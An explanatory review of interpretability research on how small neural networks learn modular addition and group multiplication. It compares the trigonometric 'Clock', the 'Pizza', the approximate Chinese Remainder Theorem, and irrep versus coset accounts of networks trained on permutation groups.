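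Both progress measures require the researcher to know the key frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues partly avoided this problem by computing excluded loss separately for all 56 frequencies and taking the highest value, which gave broadly similar curves. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) uses a measure that doesn't require frequencies. It averages each hidden feature over all pairs with the same sum and calculates the fraction of the total variation that remains, which is 1 if the features depend only on $a+b$. None of these measures predicts when a network will grok, and Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to do so.

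### Gromov's analytic solution

Gromov's network has no embeddings or attention. It has one hidden layer, and each neuron squares its input. Gromov gives each neuron a frequency $k$ and three phases, $\varphi_1$, $\varphi_2$ and $\varphi_3$, which shift its waves along the number line. The neuron adds $\cos A$ and $\cos B$, where

$$A = \frac{2\pi k a}{n} + \varphi_1, \qquad B = \frac{2\pi k b}{n} + \varphi_2$$

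and squares the result:

$$(\cos A + \cos B)^2 = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2A + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2B + \cos(A+B) + \cos(A-B)$$

Squaring thus produces the product that the addition formulas need, and $\cos(A+B)$ is the only term that depends on $a+b$. The neuron's weight to answer $c$ is $\cos(2\pi k c/n + \varphi_3)$. Multiplying this by $\cos(A+B)$ gives, among other things,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{n} + \varphi_1 + \varphi_2 - \varphi_3\right)$$

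If every neuron has $\varphi_3 = \varphi_1 + \varphi_2$, the phases drop out of this term, and every neuron raises the logit of the right answer. Every other term keeps some combination of $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$. Gromov chooses these two phases at random for each neuron, so with enough neurons these other terms nearly cancel. Extra neurons only add copies of the same frequencies with different phases. The solution uses every frequency, so all the wrong answers score about equally low, as they do modulo 7 in the last column of the table.

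Gromov then trained the same network on addition modulo 97. Both plain gradient descent and AdamW, a more elaborate optimizer, arrived at roughly these weights, which were periodic, with $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2 - \varphi_3$ clustered around zero, more tightly with AdamW. Trained networks needed fewer neurons to reach perfect accuracy than networks built from the formula, because training can find phases that cancel better than random ones. Some noise remained in the trained weights, so the formula is an idealisation. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports the same pattern with ReLU neurons. In a network trained on addition modulo 23, each of the 512 neurons had a single frequency, and together they covered all 11 frequencies.

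The solution extends to any sum of a function of $a$ and a function of $b$, such as $a^2 + b^2$. Gromov had no formula for multiplication, but *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) later supplied one. Such networks seem unable to solve some tasks. On $a^3 + ab^2 + b$, for example, test accuracy never rose above 1%.

Gromov's networks also grokked without weight decay or any other regularisation (a constraint that discourages memorising), whereas Nanda and colleagues' transformers needed some form of it. Mehendale and Chopra confirmed that the squaring network groks with weight decay set to zero. They also tested Gromov's proposed measure of how periodic a network's weights are. It rose before nearly every transformer grokked, but it also rose in all seven transformers that memorised and never generalised, and in five squaring networks trained on shuffled answers. Periodic weights alone therefore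 don't show that a network has learned to add.

### What recurs when researchers retrain the network

Nanda and colleagues repeated their analysis on four more transformers that differed from the first only in the seed.

| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

In each of the four runs, deleting the run's key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and deleting all other frequencies lowered it. The runs learned the same algorithm but mostly used different frequencies. Across the ten pairs of runs, there were three shared frequencies (31, 42 and 52), and about 2.8 matches would be expected if each run had drawn its frequencies at random.

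The six transformers that Fuentes and colleagues trained on the same task give a similar result. The researchers listed the five strongest frequencies in each run's embeddings. The 15 pairs of runs have eight matches in total, against 6.7 expected by chance. These lists are a little less informative, because an embedding can contain a frequency that the rest of the network barely uses, and each list has five frequencies regardless of how many the network uses. Eleven runs are also too few to rule out a mild preference for some frequencies.

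Nanda and colleagues then varied the training set-up. For each network that generalised, they looked for the key frequencies and measured how well a sum of cosines at those frequencies fitted the network's logits.

| Change from the main set-up | Runs | Number of key frequencies | Logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 90% of pairs used for training | 6 | 2 to 5 | 64% to 99% |
| Two layers | 5 | 3 to 5 | 84% to 92% |
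| Modulus 53 | 5 | 3 to 4 | 89% to 98% |
| Modulus 109 | 5 | 4 to 5 | 95% to 99% |
| Dropout of 50% instead of weight decay | 3 | 5 to 7 | 86% to 89% |
| Dropout of 20% instead of weight decay | 3 | 8 to 9 | 71% to 74% |

The researchers concluded that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of the algorithm. The evidence is strongest for modulus 109 and weaker for two-layer networks. The run with the 64% fit had only two key frequencies, which cannot fully explain how that network adds. The fit is also poor for networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Their embeddings were not sparse, and the researchers suspect that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of its computation, or that the runs were too short.

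Networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised without delay and still used the algorithm, so it did not depend on grokking. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of frequencies grows roughly as the logarithm of the modulus.

Later replications add better controls. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31. In all five seeds, keeping a network's strongest frequencies preserved more test accuracy than keeping random ones, and deleting the strongest did more damage than deleting random ones. This held for every number of frequencies from 2 to 14. Yet the logits of different seeds had a correlation of only 0.446. Runs that rely on different frequencies can give the same answers with quite different logits. *Feature Identification via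 the Empirical NTK* (2025) finds Fourier features another way, starting from how training on one example would change the output on another. The key frequencies again depended on the training run.

Whether two runs share a geometry depends on how many frequencies they use. Mehendale and Chopra compared 15 of Gromov's squaring networks, each of which spread its weights over most of the 48 frequencies modulo 97. The networks' strongest frequencies hardly overlapped. In an average pair, only 5% of the frequencies that were among the strongest in either network were among the strongest in both. Even so, after a single rotation of one network's hidden layer, another network's output weights produced the right answer from it 95.8% of the time, compared with 1.0% without the rotation. The same procedure failed with networks trained on multiplication or on shuffled answers. The rotation can work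 because nearly every circle is present in every network, though at different strengths. The transformers in the same study concentrated 90% of their embeddings' Fourier power in about four frequencies, so two of them may share no large circle for a rotation to match.

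## Do different architectures add in different ways?

Attention can do the multiplication that the trigonometric algorithm needs, but a network without working attention has to use another method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) concluded that the two kinds of network use different algorithms. A group centred on McGill University and the research institute Mila has since disputed this in two papers, arguing in the first that both algorithms are versions of a more general one, and in the second that one of them doesn't arise naturally.

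### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary learnable attention, like the network Nanda and colleagues studied. The other had uniform attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight, so its MLP layer receives little more than the sum of the two embeddings. Both networks placed the numbers on circles.

According to Zhong and colleagues, the network with learnable attention adds angles by the trigonometric algorithm, which they call the Clock. The network with uniform attention works with the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which lies inside the circle. With $\omega = 2\pi k/n$, the midpoint is

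$$\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The table shows the midpoints of the four pairs that add up to 2 modulo 7, at frequency 1.

| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 51° | 1.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 51° | 0.62 |
| 4 and 5 | 231° | 0.90 |
| 3 and 6 | 231° | 0.22 |

The two directions are opposite, so all four midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every other sum has its own line, and the lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name Pizza. Doubling either direction gives 103 degrees, the position of 2. A ReLU layer can roughly double an angle, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

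At a single frequency, the two algorithms give answer $c$ these logits:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\omega(a+b-c) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\omega(a+b-c)$$

The Clock and Pizza outputs are both highest at the right answer. The Pizza's output is also multiplied by the distance from the centre of the circle to the midpoint between the two numbers, so the signal is weak when the numbers are nearly opposite, like 3 and 6.

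Zhong and colleagues based two scores on these differences. Distance irrelevance is the standard deviation of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation among all pairs. It is 0 if the logit depends only on $a-b$, and close to 1 if $a-b$ has no bearing on it. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings, using the cosine similarity of the two gradients. These gradients are similar in the Pizza but generally not in the Clock.

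The network with learnable attention had a distance irrelevance of 0.85 and a gradient symmetricity of 33%, while the one with uniform attention had 0.17 and 99%. However, gradient symmetricity partly reflects the design, because any network that receives only the sum of the two embeddings has identical gradients for both, regardless of what it computes from that sum.

Deleting all but one circle from the embeddings gives more direct evidence. The accuracy of the network with uniform attention fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at particular values of $a-b$, while the other network did equally well at every value. With three circles, the network with uniform attention reached 91.4% and the other reached 100%. With one circle, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the logits of the network with uniform attention, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The 75% is little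 evidence for the Clock, because the squared correlation between the two formulas at one frequency is $8/\pi^2$, or about 0.81. *Grokking Can Be Steered* confirms that each formula explains 0.81 of the variance in logits generated from the other.

The researchers then blended the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. As the share of learnable attention rose, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock by both scores, and wider networks switched only at a higher share. These results cover only networks whose embeddings passed a strict test of circularity. Among transformers that reached full validation accuracy, 34% of those with one layer passed, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers.

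### How a ReLU layer doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues checked the doubling by running the MLP layer on every input, which doesn't explain how hundreds of neurons achieve it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for transformers with uniform attention, also modulo 59. Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has a phase $\phi$. Apart from the midpoint's distance, its activity is $\text{ReLU}[\cos(\omega(a+b)/2 + \phi)]$. Its weight to answer $c$ is $\cos(\omega c + 2\phi)$, so the output phase is twice the input phase. If the neurons' phases are spread around the circle, adding up their contributions approximates an integral, much as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

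$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(\omega c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\omega(a+b-c)$$

The ReLU cuts off the lower half of each wave, and what remains contains a wave of twice the frequency. The doubled output phases line this wave up across neurons, while everything else cancels. The ReLU is the sum of $x/2$ and $|x|/2$, and only $|x|/2$ contributes to the output. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports a consistent result. A trained network still worked perfectly after the researchers replaced its ReLU with various other functions, which they attribute to the functions' even part, the part that has the same value at $x$ and $-x$.

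In the main network of Yip and colleagues, the neurons' sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. The researchers also derived limits on the error that hold for every input, without running the network on every pair. These limits are 48% to 70%, far looser than the measured error.

To see how often the mechanism recurs, they trained 151 networks with different seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Among those 100 networks, 78 had closely doubled phases at all their key frequencies, and 54 passed a test for evenly spread phases. The sum was within 10% of the integral for 82% of the frequencies in the 100 networks. The mechanism is common but not universal, even with a fixed architecture. Across the 151 runs, the key frequencies were spread roughly evenly over the possible values. This is much better evidence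 against a built-in preference for particular frequencies than earlier studies could provide with eleven transformers.

Yip and colleagues also found something puzzling. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in their main network's logits and the Pizza formula only 86%, although uniform attention cannot multiply. Counting only the absolute-value part of the ReLUs reversed the order, with 99% for the Pizza and 85% for the Clock. The explanation is a second, weaker frequency in most neurons, at twice the main one. It adds a term proportional to

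$$-\cos\omega(a-b)\,\cos\omega(a+b-c)$$

which helps the right answer most when the two numbers are nearly opposite and the main signal is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had found the same term in extra circles, which they called accompanying pizzas, but thought that it mattered little to the final predictions. With a suitable weight, it removes most of the dependence on $a-b$. The Pizza's factor $|\cos(x/2)|$ ranges from 0 to 1, for example, while $|\cos(x/2)| - 0.42\cos x$ stays between 0.42 and 0.72.

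Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza by the pattern of its logits rather than by the circuit that produces them. By that definition, Yip and colleagues' network is closer to a Clock, even though its circuit adds the two embeddings and doubles the angle of their sum.

### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues accept that networks may carry out the steps differently, but argue that all the networks follow one abstract algorithm. The researchers model this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a problem modulo a composite number into smaller ones. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, so a number modulo 91 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If a sum leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must equal 10 modulo 91.

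Numbers that share such a remainder form a coset. Modulo 6, the cosets for division by 3 are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. A wave with frequency 2 repeats every three numbers, so a neuron with that frequency responds equally to 0 and 3. No wave repeats early when the modulus is prime, so McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as a run of neighbours on the neuron's circle. At frequency 2 modulo 7, the order around the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. A wave that peaks at 0 is also positive at 4 and 3, so {3, 0, 4} is an approximate coset.

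They assume that networks contain "simple neurons". Like the neurons in Gromov's solution, a simple neuron adds a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$ of the same frequency, each with its own phase, but it then applies a ReLU to the sum. It responds most when $a$ and $b$ are close to two particular numbers, and it raises the logits of answers close to the sum of those two numbers. The neurons of each frequency raise the logits of an approximate coset of answers, and the right answer is the one that belongs to all of these cosets.

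McCracken and colleagues also prove how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network uses $m$ random frequencies with equal weight, so that the right answer scores $m$. If

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

then with probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than $\delta m$. For a 90% chance of a margin above one tenth of $m$, five frequencies are enough modulo 59, and nine are enough for a modulus 100 times as large. The theorem explains why a few frequencies suffice but not why networks settle on so few. MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use about $n/2$ frequencies. Adding learned embeddings or another layer cuts this to a handful, and the researchers say they don't know why.

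They tested the account on MLPs and on transformers with both kinds of attention, using one to four layers and many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The number of frequencies grew logarithmically in every architecture, for both prime and composite moduli. In MLPs, they could replace the neurons in every layer with fitted sums of separate waves in $a$ and $b$ and keep full accuracy. In transformers, this worked only for the first layer. Later layers also needed waves in $a+b$, which come from multiplying waves in $a$ and $b$.

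Modulo 66, every architecture favoured frequencies that share a factor with 66 and so give exact cosets. This is the best evidence for the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, but it is mixed, because networks often learned only one such frequency alongside others that had no exact cosets. The researchers therefore loosened the definition.

The looser definition makes agreement easy to find. The paper proves that simple neurons in the first layer respond only on approximate cosets, but any single wave is positive on a run of neighbours, so the theorem adds little to the observation that the neurons are periodic. The researchers themselves attribute the proof's simplicity to their powerful definition. The comparison is also weaker for prime moduli such as 59, where any single frequency is in principle enough to determine a number. Modulo 91, by contrast, neither the remainder modulo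 7 nor the one modulo 13 is enough on its own.

### Phases, discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a more specific claim, about the geometry of the MLP layer's input. If a simple neuron has the same phase $\phi$ for both numbers, its input is

$$(\cos\omega a+\cos\omega b)\cos\phi-(\sin\omega a+\sin\omega b)\sin\phi$$

All the neurons with the same frequency then depend on two quantities, the coordinates of the sum of the two points. Over all pairs, these coordinates fill a disc, as in the Pizza. If the two phases are independent, the neurons together preserve all four coordinates, $\cos\omega a$, $\sin\omega a$, $\cos\omega b$ and $\sin\omega b$. The pairs then lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one loop for $a$ and another for $b$. The disc is a linear projection of the torus. The neurons don't receive $\cos\omega(a+b)$ before the ReLU in either case, so the Clock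 is impossible under these assumptions.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared four architectures on addition modulo 59. Two were transformers, one with uniform attention and one with learnable attention. The other two were MLPs: an additive network, which receives the sum of the two embeddings, and a concatenating network, which receives the embeddings side by side. For each neuron, the researchers recorded the input pair $(a, b)$ that produced the strongest response and the centre of mass of its responses. If a neuron has equal phases for the two inputs, its strongest response lies on the diagonal, where $a=b$.

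They measured the difference between architectures by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of points, $x$ and $y$, through a function $s$ that falls from 1 towards 0 as points move apart:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{average } s(x,x') + \text{average } s(y,y') - 2\,\text{average } s(x,y)$$

The result is zero if the two distributions are identical. The paper's appendix gives these values:

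| Architectures compared | Strongest response | Centre of mass |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform and learnable attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Additive and uniform attention | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Additive and learnable attention | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Concatenating and uniform attention | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| Concatenating and learnable attention | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Additive and concatenating | 0.289 | 0.261 |

The main text gives slightly lower values for the two kinds of attention, 0.0237 and 0.0181. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of networks. The main text implies 703 in total, while the appendix gives 703 for each architecture. On either set of values, the two attention types are closer to each other than to either MLP, although every difference is statistically significant. The learning rate was three times as high for learnable attention and the weight decay 25 times as strong, so attention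 was not the only difference.

The locations of the strongest responses are good evidence against pure Clock neurons, which would respond equally to every pair with a given sum, so their peaks would not gather on the diagonal. They are only weak evidence against mixtures, because adding a term $\cos(\omega(a+b)+2\phi)$ to a simple neuron with equal phases doesn't change which pair it responds to most strongly. The paper's appendix reports such mixtures in some first-layer neurons of networks with learnable attention, and describes the attention there as a weak nonlinearity.

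The researchers also examined networks that Zhong and colleagues published. For one frequency in the Clock network, two principal components captured over 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs. The Clock would also need only two components, but its points would form a circle, whereas the plotted points filled a disc. Any product term at that frequency must have been very small.

For deeper networks, the researchers used Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). A network provides only isolated points (here 3,481, one for each pair), so the researchers estimated the numbers by persistent homology. This method links points closer together than some threshold and raises the threshold step by step. Holes that last over a wide range of thresholds count as features of the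 shape, and short-lived ones as noise.

The researchers trained each architecture with 100 seeds at each depth from one to three layers. In the first layer, the additive network and both attention types mostly formed discs, while the concatenating network formed a torus. From the second layer on, the additive and attention networks had discs or circles, and the concatenating network had circles. The method used to identify these shapes has trouble finding small holes. Every apparent disc in the logits that the researchers checked by hand was really a ring, and discs in earlier layers could have undetected holes too. The circles in the logits are weak evidence that the networks add in the same way, since any network that adds correctly with a single frequency produces a circle there, whatever method it uses.

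### What would count as a different algorithm?

The concatenating network shows a weakness in Zhong and colleagues' scores. It has no attention, yet Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that it has the low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance of a Clock. Its distance irrelevance is high because its phases are independent. Changing $a$ or $b$ has the same effect as shifting the phases of all the neurons, and if the phases cover every combination evenly, the logits depend only on $a+b-c$. The logits of a ReLU network can therefore match the Clock's exactly even if nothing in the network multiplies two embeddings. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 for its own networks, well above Zhong and colleagues' cutoff of 0.6 for a Pizza, but this doesn't establish that they multiply in the Clock's way.

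The scores still differ between the attention types. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed them for every combination of inputs and answer, the two types' scores overlapped, so neither score could always be used to distinguish them. But the MMD between the types was 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, which the paper classifies as a very strong difference. The types may therefore have similar first-layer geometry while learnable attention makes the answer depend on the two embeddings in different ways.

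First-layer evidence bears directly on the Clock, which is supposed to form the product in attention, before the MLP layer. But it doesn't show that the rest of the computation is the same, and McCracken and colleagues' own fits differ between later layers of transformers and MLPs. Zhong and colleagues' single-circle test also needs explaining. A disc gives a weak signal for nearly opposite numbers, but their network with learnable attention did equally well whatever the difference between the two numbers.

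Whether the architectures share an algorithm also depends on how detailed a description counts as an "algorithm". The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description: the problem a system solves, how it solves it, and the physical parts that carry out the solution. In their appendix, McCracken and colleagues place the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem at the first level, where it is unsurprising that networks trained on the same task agree. Their description does rule out some possibilities, such as memorised answers and networks without periodic neurons, but it fits both the Clock and the Pizza, so it can't show which of the two a network uses.

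A more specific rule, about phases, still covers several architectures. In Gromov's solution, each neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same relation in trained two-layer networks. The doubled phases that Yip and colleagues found are the special case in which the two input phases are equal. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the probability that a ReLU network built by this rule with independent input phases adds correctly approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result that also covers networks whose neurons use square waves instead of cosines. The additive and concatenating networks can therefore follow the same rule with different phases.

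The choice of phases still affects a network's errors. A network that has lost all but one of its circles should make most of its mistakes on nearly opposite numbers if its phases are equal, but independent phases should protect it from this. Researchers therefore have reason to treat these as two algorithms when they want to predict errors or repair a damaged network, though they can treat them as one when asking whether networks add with periodic features.

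*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single ReLU neuron trained on the whole addition table need not settle on one frequency. This result limits general theories of training more than it undermines the measurements, which come from networks with hundreds of neurons.

The networks that failed Zhong and colleagues' circularity test could be a more serious exception. Their embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left it to future work to explain how these networks add. Some may contain ordinary circles that principal component analysis has mixed together, since plotting waves of different frequencies against each other gives such curves. Others may add in a way that neither the Clock nor the Pizza describes.

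## Do networks trained on other groups learn the same algorithm every time?

Addition modulo $n$ is a relatively easy case because the order of the two numbers doesn't matter and every irrep is either a rotation of the plane or a single number. Chughtai and colleagues asked whether networks trained on harder groups, such as the 120 shuffles of five objects, use a more general version of the trigonometric algorithm, and concluded that they do. Two other teams then examined networks of the same design and gave different accounts of how they work.

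### Multiplying matrices and taking the trace

The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues propose has three steps. Given two elements $a$ and $b$ and an irrep $\rho$, the network

1. looks up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$,
2. multiplies them, which gives $\rho(ab)$, and
3. gives each possible answer $c$ the logit $\text{tr}\,\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1}) = \text{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})$.

The trace, tr, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. One can always write an irrep with length-preserving matrices, whose diagonal entries never exceed 1. Among these, only the identity matrix has all 1s on its diagonal, so the trace is highest when $abc^{-1}$ is the identity, which means $c = ab$. For addition modulo $n$, the trace is $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/n)$, which is the trigonometric algorithm's logit at one frequency.

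The standard irrep, which has four rows, is the easiest large irrep of $S_5$ to picture. Each shuffle can be written as a five-row matrix of zeros and ones that moves the objects to their new places. Every such matrix leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, and removing that direction leaves the standard irrep. The trace of the five-row matrix is the number of objects that stay in place, and the trace in the standard irrep is one less. Step 3 therefore scores an answer by counting how many objects it puts in the right place. The sign irrep adds 1 if the answer has the correct parity (even or odd) and subtracts 1 if not.

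| How the answer differs from the right one | Objects in the right place | Standard | Sign | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Two objects swapped | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Three objects rotated | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two separate swaps | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Four objects rotated | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Five objects rotated | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two swapped, three rotated | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

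With the standard irrep alone, the right answer leads by 2. Adding the sign irrep with equal weight raises the lead to 3, because the closest wrong answers are one swap away and so have the opposite sign.

Chughtai and colleagues found these two irreps in their main network, an MLP with 128 hidden neurons and separate embeddings for the two shuffles. The two traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The embeddings could have used 120 independent directions but used only the 17 that belong to these irreps. Seven neurons encoded the sign irrep, 119 encoded the standard irrep, and two were never active.

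The intact network had a test loss of $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$. Removing the sign's trace from the logits raised the loss to 0.0006, removing the standard irrep's trace raised it to 7.23, and removing both raised it to 7.60. Assigning every shuffle equal probability would give a loss of 4.79. These results fit the table, since the standard irrep can identify the answer on its own, while the sign only narrows it down to 60 shuffles.

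The evidence for the second step, the multiplication, is weaker. In the standard neurons, the entries of $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ accounted for 77% of the variance and those of $\rho(ab)$ for only 11%. Deleting the $\rho(ab)$ part raised the loss to 7.55, while deleting the other parts had no effect. But the logits are a linear function of the hidden layer, so any network that answers correctly must have something in that layer that depends on $ab$, and every function of $ab$ can be written in terms of irreps. The ablation therefore shows which irreps the network relies on, but not that it computes $\rho(ab)$ by multiplying matrices.

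### What changes from run to run

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and 118, two dihedral groups (the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides), the shuffles of five and of six objects, and the even shuffles of five objects. They trained an MLP and a transformer on each group with four seeds, for 56 networks in total. For every group and design, the irreps the networks used explained at least 93% of the variance in the embeddings and output weights, averaged over seeds. Deleting the $\rho(ab)$ terms for those irreps always made the average loss worse than guessing.

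Keeping only those terms gave less consistent results. The average loss fell for all three groups of shuffles, as it should if everything else is noise. It rose for both kinds of modular addition, from $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ to 0.255 in the transformers trained on addition modulo 118. The proposed algorithm is clearly important in those networks, but it seems to leave out something they use.

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 MLPs on $S_5$, changing only the seed, to see how much the choice of irreps varies. The sign and standard irreps appeared most often. The two five-row irreps and the other four-row irrep, which is the standard irrep multiplied by the sign, appeared less often and about equally. The six-row irrep never appeared. Most runs used two irreps, typically the sign and the standard one, but some used more. Transformers consistently used fewer irreps than MLPs even though they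 had more parameters. Because of this variation, the researchers accept only the weak form of universality.

The preferences are much stronger than in modular addition, where Yip and colleagues found the frequencies spread roughly evenly over 151 runs. This is expected because, modulo a prime, relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other without changing the addition table, so no frequency should be easier to learn than another. No such relabelling of $S_5$ turns one of its irreps into another, so some may be easier to learn.

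Chughtai and colleagues expected the number of rows to determine which irreps are easy to learn, and this was only partly right. The sign irrep consistently appeared first, at around epoch 250 in the main network, compared with epoch 50,000 for the standard irrep. But networks often learned five-row irreps, and they learned the standard irrep more often than its sign-multiplied version, which has the same number of rows and performs better for weights of the same overall size.

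### Neurons that respond to cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of the same design on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$, the shuffles of six objects, and rejected the matrix account. Their own account relies on subgroups, which are parts of a group that are themselves groups. For example, of the 120 shuffles of five cards in $S_5$, the 24 that leave the last card in place form a subgroup, because doing any two of them in a row still leaves that card in place. Combining a fixed shuffle with every member of a subgroup gives a coset. The cosets of this subgroup sort the 120 shuffles into five sets of 24, either by where the last card goes or by which card ends up last, depending on the order of combination.

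Stander and colleagues noticed that a typical neuron receives only a few distinct values from each shuffle, and that the value depends on the shuffle's coset. One of their examples is a neuron that tests whether the combined shuffle moves the card in position 5 to position 1. Suppose the first shuffle moves that card to position $j$, and the second moves whichever card is in position $k$ to position 1. The card from position 5 ends up in position 1 only if $j = k$. The neuron assigns the five positions the values

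$$v = (4,\ 2,\ 0,\ -2,\ -4)$$

and its input is $v_k - v_j$, which is zero only if $j = k$.

The ReLU discards negative inputs. If $j = 2$ and $k = 4$, for example, the input is −2 − 2 = −4, so the neuron outputs zero even though the card has not ended up in position 1. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers these cases. When either neuron is active, it raises the scores of all the answers that do not move the card from position 5 to position 1. Together, the pairs of neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and final positions rule out every answer except the right one.

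To test this, Stander and colleagues compared each neuron with all 156 subgroups of $S_5$, or all 1,455 subgroups of $S_6$. They added up the variance of the neuron's values within each coset and divided by the total variance to get a score, which is 0 when the values are constant on every coset. More than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup, most of them below one millionth. Deleting the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

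When they also reversed the sign of one shuffle's contribution to the neurons, accuracy fell to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%. This fits the example, where only the difference between the two values matters. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which makes each neuron respond whenever its input isn't zero, lowered the average loss from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$.

Stander and colleagues give several reasons for rejecting the matrix account:

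- Apart from the sign, they found no sign that the embeddings store an irrep's matrices or that the hidden layer multiplies them.
- The matrix account doesn't predict that neurons will be constant on cosets, or that an absolute value will improve the network.
- Neurons that respond to the same coset have similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. For neurons whose subgroups are only conjugate (the same except for which card they fix, for instance), the average is about zero, even though such neurons often use the same irrep.
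- Some coset circuits appear under one irrep in one run and under a different irrep in another. The matrix account would count these as two circuits, although they behave identically.

They also explain why the logits resemble traces. A network that counts how many cosets an answer shares with the correct one produces logits that correlate with the trace. With the five cards, the two counts are the same, because each card in the right place is one shared coset. We therefore can't distinguish between the accounts using the logits alone.

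The two accounts are closer than this list suggests, because a neuron can both respond to cosets and be built from an irrep. A single column of the shuffle's five-row matrix records where the last card goes, so any value that depends only on where that card goes is a weighted sum of matrix entries.

### Five vectors that the shuffles permute

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that the neurons do have both properties, and identified a further structure that explains them. The matrices of an irrep can sometimes permute a finite set of vectors. The standard irrep of $S_5$, for example, permutes the five vectors made by subtracting the average of (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and so on from each of them. These vectors are evenly spaced in a four-dimensional space, and the matrix for each shuffle rearranges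 them exactly as the shuffle rearranges the five objects. With four objects, the vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and Wu and colleagues extracted this tetrahedron from the weights of a network trained on $S_4$. A network trained on the even shuffles of five objects had vectors at the corners of an icosahedron.

In the circuit they describe, each ordered pair of vectors has its own neuron, or several neurons that together act as one. The standard irrep therefore needs 25 neurons, one for each combination of a card's starting and final positions. Each neuron measures the five vectors along a direction $\mathbf{a}$, which gives five numbers that add up to zero, like the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset example. The coset account doesn't describe how the numbers in different neurons are related. According to Wu and colleagues, all the neurons in a circuit share the same $\mathbf{a}$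 and therefore the same five numbers.

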